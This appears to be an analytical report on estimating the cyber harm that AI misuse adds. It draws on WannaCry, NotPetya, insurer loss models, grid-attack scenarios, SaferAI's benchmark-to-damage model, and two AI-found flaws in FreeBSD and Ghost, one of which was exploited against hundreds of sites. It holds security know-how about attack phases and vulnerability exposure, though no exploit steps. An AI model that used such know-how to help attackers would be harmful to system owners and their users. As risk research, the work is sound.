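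Separate break-ins can also have a common cause. Akira accounted for more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, and 86% of Akira's attacks were on companies with a SonicWall device, a firewall that also provides remote access. To turn this into a measure of risk, an analyst needs to know what share of At-Bay's clients had one. If 20% did, those clients were about 25 times as likely as the others to make an Akira claim, but only about six times as likely if half did.

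### WannaCry and NotPetya

The ransomware WannaCry was one of two attacks in 2017 that spread through the same flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a patch for supported versions on 14 March, and a working exploit became public a month later. Attackers released WannaCry on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It copied itself from one unpatched machine to another and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. At $4 billion, the loss would be about $20,000 per computer. England's National Health Service estimated that hospitals and clinics had cancelled over 19,000 appointments.

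NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. Attackers distributed it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread within company networks using the Windows flaw and passwords it collected from infected machines. The passwords let it infect patched machines too. It destroyed data, and paying the ransom didn't bring the data back. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* puts the damage at more than $10 billion and reports that the shipping company Maersk stopped operating for a week.

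NotPetya probably caused more damage than WannaCry, because it could also spread to machines without the flaw and its victims could not easily recover their data. Organizations had more time to patch before NotPetya. In the earlier patching example with a 30-day half-life, about 33% of machines would still be vulnerable after 59 days, when WannaCry struck, and 18% after 105, when NotPetya did. An internet scan would also have missed most of the machines NotPetya reached, since they were on internal networks.

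People can limit such attacks once they notice them. Henderson and colleagues describe companies that switched off their computers by hand as news of NotPetya spread. Extrapolating from an outbreak's initial rate would therefore overstate the losses.

### How insurers estimate catastrophes

Insurers need to estimate losses larger than any they have seen, and they have few events to learn from, so some build scenarios. In one from Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, hackers leave 93 million Americans without power. According to Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*, the economic loss could reach $1 trillion, with more than $70 billion in insurance claims.

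Others adapt models of disease, in which infected companies spread an attack to susceptible ones until the infected companies recover. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) fits such a model to attacks by the ransomware group LockBit over about three months in 2024. The data don't include the victims' sizes, so the study estimates them from the general distribution of company sizes. This seriously limits the model's use for estimating losses, since larger companies tend to lose more.

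Henderson and colleagues instead looked for a statistical pattern. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events with at least two victims, and found more than 150, covering over 5,000 claims. They measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims the data contained that year. The sizes were consistent with a *power law*, in which

**share of events larger than x is proportional to x^−(α − 1)**

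Their best estimate of α was 1.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times (10^0.74) as rare. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 1.8 times (10/5.5) as much expected loss as the one before. If this continued forever, the average loss would be infinite. Real losses have some limit, but the estimated average would depend heavily on the limit the analyst chose.

The data don't establish that the pattern continues to such extremes, because two other distributions, in which huge events are rarer, fitted the claims about equally well. The number of victims is also only a rough guide to the loss.

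The table shows Henderson and colleagues' estimates of how often to expect events at least as large as the 2023 attacks on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of the data.

| Size of event | Average years between events | Standard deviation in years |
|---|---|---|
| As large as MOVEit | 4 | 3 |
| 10 times as large | 28 | 40 |
| 100 times as large | 206 | 621 |

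They value a MOVEit-sized event at $2 billion, which implies a $200 billion event about every 206 years. That figure is an average across calculations, so the annual probability could be higher than 1 in 206. For example, if half the calculations gave 20 years and half gave 392, the average would be 206 years, but the average annual probability would be about 2.6%, or 1 in 38. The standard deviation is three times the average, so this difference could be important.

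The claims end in 2024, and the model makes no adjustment for AI. No insurer appears to have published a catastrophe model revised for AI in 2026. If AI doubled the number of multi-victim events without changing their sizes, the 206 years would fall to 103. If it instead doubled the size of every event, they would fall to about 123.

### A cyberattack that causes a $100 billion blackout

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that a cyberattack on the grid would cause $100 billion in damage only if it left around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about $140 in damage per person per day.

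GovAI calls the $100 billion scenario four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. In 2015, Russian military hackers left over 200,000 Ukrainians without power for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). If that outage lasted six hours, it totaled about 1.2 million person-hours without power. The $100 billion scenario totals 16.8 billion person-hours, or 14,000 times as many. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an intermediate scenario in which a leading state's hackers cut power to about a million customers and cause billions of dollars in losses.

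GovAI considered two ways to cause the larger blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a blackout that spreads across the grid and then keep operators from restoring power. The main limit on both appears to be operational capacity, because attackers would need to coordinate different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither is blocked by a single technical obstacle that AI could remove.

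The harm attackers can do depends partly on how many operations they can run at once. Suppose they must disable 50 targets at the same time, and each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success. If they can attack only 50 targets, their chance of disabling them all is about 0.5%. If they can attack 60, their chance of disabling at least 50 is about 97%. An AI model that helped them manage ten more operations could therefore matter more than one that found another flaw. Real attempts would not be independent, since defenders who detected one could warn other targets.

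GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safety measures specific to it, because AI that let less skilled attackers carry it out would probably pose worse dangers in other areas. Leading states may already have the capacity, but fear of retaliation restrains them outside active conflict. That restraint may be weaker against a country with little ability to retaliate. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela’s grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) reports an attack on such a country on 3 January. GovAI thinks $10 billion attacks are qualitatively easier and may provide more useful thresholds.

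Counts of exposed industrial devices are a poor guide to the risk of widespread failure. A scan by Yaben and colleagues found about 39,200 systems using five industrial protocols, but many control a single building or a small site. Multiplying that number by an average loss assumes that each compromised device adds the same damage. In a grid attack, the first few compromised devices might cause only local failures, while a later one could start a blackout across several states.

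Analysts would learn more by identifying who operates each device, how much power it controls, and whether an attacker could use it to reach more important systems. They would also need to know how quickly operators could restore power by hand. A few dozen connections into major substations could add far more to the risk of a national blackout than ten thousand more exposed building controllers, which might add almost nothing.

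## Models that link AI capability to expected harm

Estimating how much harm a better AI model adds requires combining data on the systems attackers might hit, including their exposure, patching and losses, with evaluations of the AI capabilities attackers might use. The most detailed public attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report by SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. The report converts AI test scores into expected damage in dollars per year. It models the attackers in detail, but mostly assumes that they can find enough vulnerable victims.

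### Nine scenarios and a baseline without AI

SaferAI's researchers worked with four cybersecurity experts to choose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of victim and a method.

| Scenario | Attackers | How the attack begins |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | One amateur | Deceptive emails |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three criminals | Bought passwords |
| Sale of stolen access | One to three criminals | Emails that install password-stealing software |
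| Denial of service | About ten professionals | A flood of traffic |
| Ransomware, small firm | About ten professionals | A flaw in an internet-facing application |
| Ransomware, large firm | About ten professionals | A flaw in an internet-facing application |
| Sabotage, mid-size power company | A leading cyber institution | A zero-day in a firewall |
| Sabotage, large power company | A leading cyber institution | A zero-day in a remote-access product |
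| Espionage, weapons maker | A leading state's top cyber unit | Malware that keeps rewriting its own code |

Four of the nine scenarios begin with a software flaw, so data on exposed systems and patching are directly relevant only to those four. In the two sabotage scenarios, the flaw is a zero-day, so patch rates don't matter at the start of the attack.

Each scenario multiplies the four factors from the method of Murray and colleagues:

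**expected annual damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success**

An actor can be one person or a group. To estimate the probability of success, the researchers divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. They estimate the chance of completing each step if the previous one succeeded, then multiply these chances together. This treats every step as all or nothing, so an attacker who steals half the data counts as either succeeding or failing.

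The researchers first estimate each factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI. They publish one of these baselines in full, for ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. It starts with about 700 "affiliates", who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger gangs. About 200 of these affiliates are groups of roughly ten skilled people. An estimated 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten groups.

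Three ways of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 per group per year, and the researchers chose 200. The steps of the attack have probabilities between 50% (running malicious code) and 90% (collecting data), apart from two preparatory steps that they treat as certain. Together these give a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, averaged over those who pay and those who don't. The expected damage is therefore

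10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year,

from 128 successful attacks.

Some of these inputs conflict. The figure of 350 attempts is based on an assumed three to four successes per person per year, or about 35 for a ten-person group, but 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate produce only about 13. The researchers also compared their result with known ransom payments. If all affiliates earned as much per person as these groups do in the model, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with an estimated $813 million worldwide in 2024. This is good evidence that the baseline is roughly the right order of magnitude, but two factors could still be wrong in opposite directions and offset each other.

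### From test scores to dollars

SaferAI uses two benchmarks to represent AI capability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities that outsiders reported for a reward, and SaferAI uses the version in which the model has to detect the flaw.

Each factor in the equation depends on one of the benchmarks. BountyBench is a reasonable guide to initial access because some of its tasks involve attacking internet-facing software. The link between Cybench and the size of a ransom is much weaker. The researchers justify using Cybench by noting that some of its puzzles involve cryptography and that good encryption helps an extortionist, but they acknowledge that ransoms may have little to do with either benchmark.

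SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine estimated how AI would change each factor in the small-firm ransomware scenario. For example, they estimated attackers' chance of getting into the network if the attackers had a model that could solve every task up to a given level of difficulty. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and gave a best guess, a range and a level of confidence for each. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated everything again. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

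To use the experts' answers, SaferAI has to convert a real model's score into the hardest task the model can solve, and its method is crude. The best BountyBench agent the researchers knew of had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty among 47. The researchers added up these ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the sum of the ranks stayed within that total. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

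For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, such as a malware analyst and a defender of company networks. One human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the experts' answers by drawing values from their ranges many times. Each draw takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest, and averaging each factor separately would hide this.

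### What the models found

SaferAI compared the baseline with the best AI systems of October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that could solve even the hardest of the selected tasks. With the 2025 systems, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for ransomware attacks on large firms and for espionage.

The simulated experts explained the falls by saying that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the researchers found that part of the effect came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a distribution whose average is

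(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

Suppose the baseline for the number of groups has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 70. The average is 18.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 11, but gives a narrower range of 5 to 20, the average falls to 11.5. The model's output would show AI reducing the number of attackers by more than a third, although the expert expected an increase. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers. The same problem could hide some of the uplift in the other scenarios that use simulated experts.

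SaferAI had estimates from both human and simulated experts for the small-firm scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one.

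The human experts also disagreed among themselves about quantities, and they disagreed more when the AI was more capable. One question was whether AI would let new groups enter the ransomware business, which a hacking benchmark can't settle. Some thought it would, but others replied that the main barrier was not technical, because gangs choose affiliates they trust and at least one had required a deposit of one bitcoin.

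The ranges are very wide even with simulated experts alone. For small-firm ransomware, they give these totals:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| System that solves the hardest tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely value nearly doubles between the two rows, but the two ranges mostly overlap. The difference between the $103 million and the $102 million baseline is not a measure of how much harm the 2025 systems added, because the baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, which generally does not give the most likely value of a simulated total.

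No single factor explained most of the uplift across the scenarios. The researchers measured each factor's contribution by its logarithm. For instance, if AI doubled the number of attempts and made each one 1.5 times as likely to succeed, total damage would triple. The extra attempts would account for 63% of the uplift (log 2 / log 3) and the higher success rate for 37%. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts predicted that groups would limit their attacks to avoid detection. The models also provided no clear evidence that AI would help ransomware groups move from attacking small firms to attacking large ones.

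SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers. They think the models can help with comparisons, such as which attack steps defenders should focus on. That seems right for large differences on which human and simulated experts agree, but the effect of narrower ranges shows that comparisons can also be wrong.

The results are also out of date. The October 2025 level assumes a model that solves 55% of the Cybench tasks tested, but Mythos Preview later scored close to the maximum on existing benchmarks. The hypothetical system is probably a better guide to what attackers with unrestricted access to today's best models could do. However, once a model solves every task, the estimated damage would stay the same for any more capable model.

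SaferAI assumes attackers have unrestricted access, so its estimates are too high where safeguards work. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets around the safeguards.

### Where exposure data would enter

The small-firm baseline uses almost no measurements of exposure. It treats the supply of victims as unlimited because there are tens of millions of small firms and many patch slowly. For the slow patching, it cites a British government report that 10% of devices may remain unpatched four months after a patch appears. The baseline uses more data on defences inside the network, including surveys in which 34% of medium-sized companies required a second proof of identity at login and 34% of businesses kept a backup physically separate from the internet. These figures inform the later steps of the attack, such as moving between machines and destroying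 backups.

Exposure data could improve the model in two places, starting with the number of attempts. In the terms of the harm formula, N × c × u is the number of exposed systems that have both the vulnerable configuration and no patch. If attackers try each of these systems once, then for a single flaw

**attempts = the smaller of (actors × attempts per actor) and (N × c × u).**

Suppose 40,000 firms of the right size have an affected gateway, 25% of the gateways have the necessary settings, and 40% of those are unpatched. That leaves 4,000 targets, enough for the baseline's 2,000 attempts a year. If AI tripled the number of attempts the groups could make to 6,000, they would run out of targets, and actual attempts would only double to 4,000.

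Attackers can switch to another flaw when this happens, so SaferAI's assumption is plausible for ransomware against small firms in general, but less so for one flaw in one product. A limit also matters when there are few suitable victims, as with large power companies.

If AI makes attackers faster, more systems are still unpatched when they attack. In the earlier patching example, the pool of unpatched systems was nearly four times as large on day 5 as on day 80. An expert estimating "attempts per actor" may or may not account for this effect, so it would be better to model it explicitly with a patching curve.

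The other place is the probability of initial access. The baseline value is 60%, but this applies only to attackers who have already scanned the internet and found a firm with a vulnerable application. If attackers tried the exploit on every exposed gateway in the example, their chance of getting in on each attempt would be 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 6%. The chance of completing the whole attack would fall from 6.4% to 0.64%, but attackers would make many more attempts because each would take less preparation.

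Analysts have to choose one of these definitions of an attempt and use it throughout. If they limit the attempts to vulnerable systems and also multiply the success rate by c × u, they adjust for the same safe systems twice.

The harm formula also provides a check on the model, because both estimate the number of successful attacks. If all the flaws in use left 50,000 firms of this size vulnerable, SaferAI's estimate of 128 successes would mean that this type of group compromised about one in 390 of them each year. Insurers with scan data on their clients could test whether that rate is realistic.

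### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, examines where AI would save attackers the most effort. The researchers assembled a set of typical attacks using more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and incident records from Google's security teams. Experts then estimated how much effort each phase of an attack takes relative to the others.

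Murray and colleagues call a phase of an attack a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources, and say the next step is to measure how much AI reduces that amount. If writing the exploit takes 40% of the resources and AI cuts that by 75%, the whole attack takes 30% fewer resources. If choosing targets takes 5%, eliminating that work entirely saves only 5%. This is a good way to decide what capability evaluations should test, because it focuses on the steps that limit attackers.

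The method relies on data about past attacks, not on how many systems have a particular flaw. But the share of exposed systems with the flaw can determine which phase is the bottleneck. If 40% of exposed systems are vulnerable, an attacker who tests them at random needs an average of 2.5 tries to find one. If 1% are vulnerable, the average is 100. With an automated scan, even 100 tries may take little effort, but the difference could be large when each target needs careful research.

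Getting from a cost reduction to an estimate of harm takes several more steps. If an attack becomes 30% cheaper, attackers might carry out 43% more attacks on the same budget, keep the savings, or choose harder targets. Which they do depends on how many suitable targets remain and what limits the attackers besides money.

### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

Jackson and colleagues want to replace the capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies with estimates of the probability of harm. They object that most current thresholds are yes-or-no limits and use vague words such as "meaningful". Many also compare a new model with earlier AI, so each increase in danger can look small even if the total is large. A few developers have been more precise. Magic set a threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed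 a threshold at a doubling of productivity on important hacking tasks, but later removed it. Both thresholds measure attackers' efficiency, so estimating harm from them would still require data on victims.

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks. Each node represents an uncertain quantity, such as the quality of AI-written malware, and arrows show which quantities affect others. When new evidence changes the probabilities at one node, the network recalculates the rest.

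Exposure data would fit naturally into this structure. Suppose analysts think that either 1% or 10% of exposed servers have the settings a flaw requires, and consider the two equally likely. They then inspect the settings of 50 randomly chosen servers and find none with the risky combination. If the true share were 10%, the chance of this result would be 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. If it were 1%, the chance would be 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. The updated probability of the higher share is

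0.005 / (0.005 + 0.605) ≈ 0.8%.

The expected share of vulnerable servers falls from 5.5% to about 1.1%, and the expected harm also falls by a factor of five. A sample of 50 servers would have changed the estimate more than many capability evaluations could.

The proposal accounts for defensive measures and the wider environment as well as AI capabilities, but its worked example is AI-assisted phishing. Phishing targets people instead of flaws in exposed software, so the example doesn't test the use of scan results and patch rates.

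SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, though simpler ones. They can combine the steps into an overall probability of success, but they can't use success at one step to update the chance of success at any other. Jackson and colleagues want networks that can make such updates, including by working backwards from an attack to its likely causes. They describe Monte Carlo simulation as an alternative to Bayesian networks that typically needs extensive historical data. SaferAI combines the two by running Monte Carlo simulations on a Bayesian network, using ranges from experts.

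A more flexible network needs more estimates, which somebody has to keep current. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a network by giving it the information available before a real incident and checking whether it predicts what happened. This test would be more informative than asking experts whether the diagram looks right, though a single correct prediction wouldn't show that the probabilities were accurate.

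### The industry's guidance

The Frontier Model Forum takes a less quantitative approach. Its February 2026 guidance covers the capability thresholds that member companies broadly agree on, ways to test for them, and the safeguards to apply once a model reaches one. A company could add exposure data to the threat model the guidance recommends, but the decision to apply safeguards would still depend mainly on capability.

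The guidance also tells companies to weigh a model's benefits to defenders. Exposure data would help, because counting every flaw the model finds as a benefit would overstate how much it helps system owners who patch slowly.

### Whether to forecast the total directly

SaferAI's method divides the problem into small questions. In a public exchange with the researchers, one critic argued that it would be more accurate to describe a new AI model to experts and ask them for the total annual damage. The critic's main reason was that multiplying separate estimates can miss how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, heavy losses make victims spend more on security, and the easiest targets run out. The estimates can also miss that a government might intervene if the damage became severe enough.

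The small-firm baseline shows how much these responses could matter. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 6.4% to 9.6%. With 2,000 attempts, annual damage rises from $102 million to $154 million. Each attempt also earns more ransom, about $15,800 on average instead of $10,600. If this attracts 50% more attempts, damage reaches $230 million. If defenders then improve enough to bring the chance of success back to 6.4%, damage returns to $154 million. In that case the simple estimate would be right, but only because the two large responses it omits, more attempts and better defense, happen to offset each other.

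The researchers agreed that fixed assumptions are probably the biggest weakness of their models, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. Two experts asked to estimate total harm may imagine different attackers and victims, so an analyst learns little from their disagreement. The researchers cited older studies in which dividing up a question led to better estimates, though they accepted that the results might not apply to AI and hacking. They also argued that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from, which defenders need to know to choose what to fix.

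The critic answered that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree about every factor but still expect very different totals, they must disagree about how the factors combine. SaferAI's equation would hide that disagreement because the organisers have already chosen its structure.

This is a strong objection to treating the model's total as a forecast, but a weaker one to dividing up the problem. SaferAI asks experts how AI would change the number of attackers and attempts, so their answers may include attackers drawn in by profit. The models more clearly omit defenders' responses, since they explicitly hold defences constant. A direct forecast could include both effects, but nobody would know whether a particular expert had considered them.

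Making direct forecasts as well as detailed models would take little extra effort. The researchers hope to use the forecasts to check the models, since a large gap between the two would show that something was missing from one of them. They could later test both against data on actual losses. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers know they have to revise it. SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents, but it could do so using evidence such as Resilience's insurance claims.

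### What measured exposure could settle

Better exposure data would make only a small difference to SaferAI's total for small-firm ransomware. The baseline's plausible range is 1 to 40 for the number of criminal groups and 25% to 90% for the probability of initial access. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the number of groups, which internet scans can't measure, accounts for about half of the uncertainty in the total (measured as the variance of its logarithm), and initial access accounts for only about 6%. SaferAI's own analysis, which uses a different measure, divides the uncertainty more evenly among its four main factors across the nine scenarios.

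The data would matter much more in an estimate for a particular flaw, because the share of systems in a vulnerable configuration is more uncertain than any factor in the ransomware baseline. Measuring that share could rule out most of its possible range before anyone asked an expert about AI.

Repeated measurements could also settle part of the dispute about adaptation. If defenders are responding to AI, patching half-lives should get shorter and fewer management pages should be exposed to the internet. If attackers are running out of easy targets, the pool of vulnerable systems should shrink and attackers should move to products they used to ignore. Scans can track all of these changes, although a shrinking pool alone wouldn't show whether the cause was patching, retirement or attacks.

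Matching scan results to victims is harder. SaferAI's small-firm scenario covers firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and a scan doesn't show which IP addresses belong to them. Insurers' client records would help more than a larger public scan.

Researchers also can't tell from exposure data whether AI models with higher benchmark scores make real attackers more successful. The best evidence would come from experiments that compare attackers with and without AI. SaferAI's researchers note that these are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can recruit a leading state's best hackers for a realistic trial. Such experiments also can't measure the effect of AI systems that don't exist yet, so risk models will still depend on expert judgement for those systems, even with accurate counts of the machines at risk.

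## Two AI-found flaws worked through

The harm formula gives very different estimates for two flaws that Claude found. CVE-2026-4747 is in the file server of FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. CVE-2026-26980 is in Ghost, software for publishing blogs and newsletters. The FreeBSD flaw was the more impressive technical result, but criminals used the Ghost flaw to hack hundreds of websites. A rough calculation for the year after each patch puts the expected harm from the Ghost flaw almost 50 times higher. Many of the inputs are assumptions, so the true ratio could be very different.

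### The FreeBSD flaw

Carlini and colleagues presented the FreeBSD flaw in April 2026 as a striking example of what Mythos Preview could do. An attacker who exploits the flaw can run code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and so take complete control of the machine.

According to FreeBSD's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026), a machine faces this danger only if it has loaded a module called kgssapi.ko and the attacker can send packets to its NFS server, which shares files over a network. The module supports a secure form of login, usually through Kerberos, that many file servers don't use. Other programs that use a related library could also be vulnerable, but FreeBSD knew of none in its base system.

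Public descriptions differ on whether the attacker must log in. FreeBSD's notice says that a client can trigger the faulty check without authenticating first, but it then describes the attack on the kernel as open to "an authenticated user". Anthropic lists the flaw as "unauthenticated". The official CVSS score assumes that the attacker has at least a basic account:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × **0.62** × 0.85 + 5.87 = 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8.

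If the attacker needs no account, the weight of 0.62 becomes 0.85 and the score rises to 9.8. The Ghost flaw has a score of 9.4, so this disagreement determines which of the two flaws counts as more severe.

Exploit code for the FreeBSD flaw was public by 1 April, six days after the notice. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-4747* listed its EPSS score as 0.2% that month. By August the score had risen to 1.9%, according to OpenCVE (2026), but the flaw was still not in CISA's KEV catalogue. There seems to be no public record of an attack that used it.

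### The Ghost flaw

The Ghost flaw lets anyone on the internet read a site's database without logging in, including a key that can be used to edit the site's articles. Ghost released a patch on 16 February, seven weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GitHub Advisory Database's *Ghost has a SQL injection in Content API* (2026) credits Nicholas Carlini "using Claude" with the discovery.

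On 7 May, 80 days after the patch, XLab, a research team at the Chinese security firm Qianxin, noticed that attackers had added code to articles on a client's site (*Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks*, 2026). The code showed visitors a fake test of whether they were human, meant to trick them into installing malware.

XLab then searched other sites for the same kind of code. It had found 156 affected domains by 10 May and more than 700 by 17 May. Its breakdown by sector totals 765 domains, including 368 personal blogs or independent sites and 21 education sites, some of them at Harvard and Oxford. At least two groups were responsible, and they sometimes replaced each other's code on the same site. XLab warned the victims it could contact, but most did not reply.

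CVE-2026-26980 is the only exploited CVE that Garrity found in Anthropic's programme. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-26980 (GCVE-0-2026-26980)* (2026), it was still missing from CISA's catalogue on 21 September, four months after XLab counted hundreds of victims. The FreeBSD flaw's absence from that catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody has exploited it.

EPSS gave little warning of the Ghost attacks. A copy of the GitHub advisory captured no later than 18 May shows the flaw at the 26th percentile, so about three quarters of all CVEs had higher scores. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26980* records a score of 63.5% on 22 May, after the attacks had spread, and 16.5% on 15 June. By September the score had risen to 70.2%. These scores are forecasts for the next 30 days, so they can reasonably fall after a wave of attacks. But an analyst estimating q for the year after the patch should ignore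 them and set q to 1, because attackers have already used the flaw.

### How many Ghost sites were vulnerable

There are published figures for two of the three factors that determine the number of vulnerable Ghost sites.

**Exposed systems (N).** SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites* cites the developer's figure of over 100,000 active sites. Ghost reports 30,144 customers on Ghost(Pro), its own hosting service, and had already patched their sites when it announced the flaw. If each customer has one site, the owners of about 70,000 other sites had to install the patch themselves.

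Ghost co-founder O'Nolan writes in *Democratising publishing* that most Ghost sites do not use Ghost(Pro), so there should be more than 30,000 others, which gives a lower limit. The high value of 100,000 is an assumption, since "over 100,000" has no upper limit.

**Vulnerable configuration (c).** This share should be close to 100%. The flaw is in a part of Ghost that is public by design, and it affects every version from 3.24.0 to 6.19.0. Ghost told owners that no setting in the software would protect them, although they could temporarily block the attack with a firewall rule. Nobody seems to have measured how many did, or how many sites run versions too old to have the flaw, so the range of 80% to 100% is an assumption.

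**Unpatched share (u).** The best evidence is WebTechSurvey's *CVE-2026-22595* (2026), a page about a different flaw, from January. It counts 6,767 sites running versions affected by that flaw, or 48% of the Ghost sites WebTechSurvey detected. All those versions also have the database flaw. WebTechSurvey must have detected only about 14,100 Ghost sites, fewer than half the number of Ghost(Pro) customers, so its percentage is more useful than its total.

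The 48% could be too low for the sites that attackers could target in May, because it leaves out other vulnerable versions and the sites WebTechSurvey detected may include some on Ghost(Pro). If 30% of the detected sites were on Ghost(Pro) and fully updated, 69% of the rest would be vulnerable. The 48% could also be too high, because the page dates from March at the latest and the undated scan may have taken place before the patch existed. A central value of 50% seems reasonable. The low value of 25% is roughly what the earlier patching example, with its 30-day half-life, gives for day 80, and the high value of 80% is an assumption.

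| Ghost | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, exposed sites not on Ghost(Pro) | 30,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| c, share in a vulnerable configuration | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| u, share unpatched when attacks began | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| **N × c × u, vulnerable sites** | **6,000** | **33,000** | **80,000** |

### How many FreeBSD servers were vulnerable

No equivalent figures seem to exist for the FreeBSD flaw. Shodan's page on it gives no count of exposed machines, and a count of all FreeBSD machines would help little because most may not share files over the internet. Every value in the table is an assumption. N covers only FreeBSD file servers that an outsider can reach, and c is the share of those with the module loaded.

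| FreeBSD | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, exposed file servers | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| c, share with the module loaded | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| u, share unpatched when the attack comes | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| **N × c × u, vulnerable servers** | **0.6** | **75** | **6,750** |

The range for N is wide because organisations normally keep file servers on internal networks, but some expose them by mistake or for convenience. The high value for u is for an attack in the first week, when exploit code was already public, and the low value is for an attack several months later.

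The estimate ranges from less than one server to several thousand. Reporting only the central figure of 75 would be misleading, because nobody has measured any of the factors used to calculate it.

### From vulnerable systems to expected harm

The remaining factors are the probability that attackers use the flaw (q), the share of unpatched systems they compromise (a) and the average loss per compromise (L).

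For the FreeBSD flaw, extending the two EPSS scores to a year gives about 2% and 21%, so q runs from 2% to 20%, with a central value of 7%. The central value of a is 10%, and its range is wide, from 2% to 50%, mainly because of the disagreement about whether an attacker must log in. An attacker who needs an account can't enter most servers just by scanning for them. The central loss is $200,000, which is close to At-Bay's average insurance claim, assuming each victim has one vulnerable server. The range for the loss is $20,000 to $2 million.

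For the Ghost flaw, the 765 victims XLab found are 2.3% of the central estimate of 33,000 vulnerable sites. XLab probably missed some, such as sites the owner had already cleaned or sites where attackers copied data without changing any pages. The central value for *a* is therefore 3%, with a range of 1% to 10%.

A high value of 10% is plausible because the attacks were still spreading when XLab made its last count. XLab's total grew by about 87 sites a day between 10 and 17 May. At that rate, it would have reached 10% of the high estimate of vulnerable sites, or 8,000, in early August. Some of that growth may have come from better searching, since XLab recognised the second group's code only during its later search.

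The loss per Ghost site is probably far below an average insurance claim, because almost half the victims were personal blogs or independent sites. An owner has to update the software, remove the added code and replace the stolen keys, which might cost $2,500 in labour and lost business. Visitors' losses would add another $2,500 if 5,000 people visited a typical site while it was infected, 0.1% of them installed the malware and each of those lost $500. The central value for L is therefore $5,000, with a range of $500 to $50,000. These figures are all assumptions, because no source reports what the victims or their visitors lost.

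| | Ghost | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable systems, N × c × u | 33,000 | 75 |
| q, probability of use in attacks | 1 | 0.07 |
| a, share of those compromised | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| L, average loss per compromise | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| **H, central estimate** | **$5 million** | **$105,000** |
| H with every factor low | $30,000 | $5 |
| H with every factor high | $400 million | $1.35 billion |

XLab counted 765 victims, so the lowest Ghost estimate, which implies only 60, is too low. At a loss of $500 per victim, the minimum is about $380,000.

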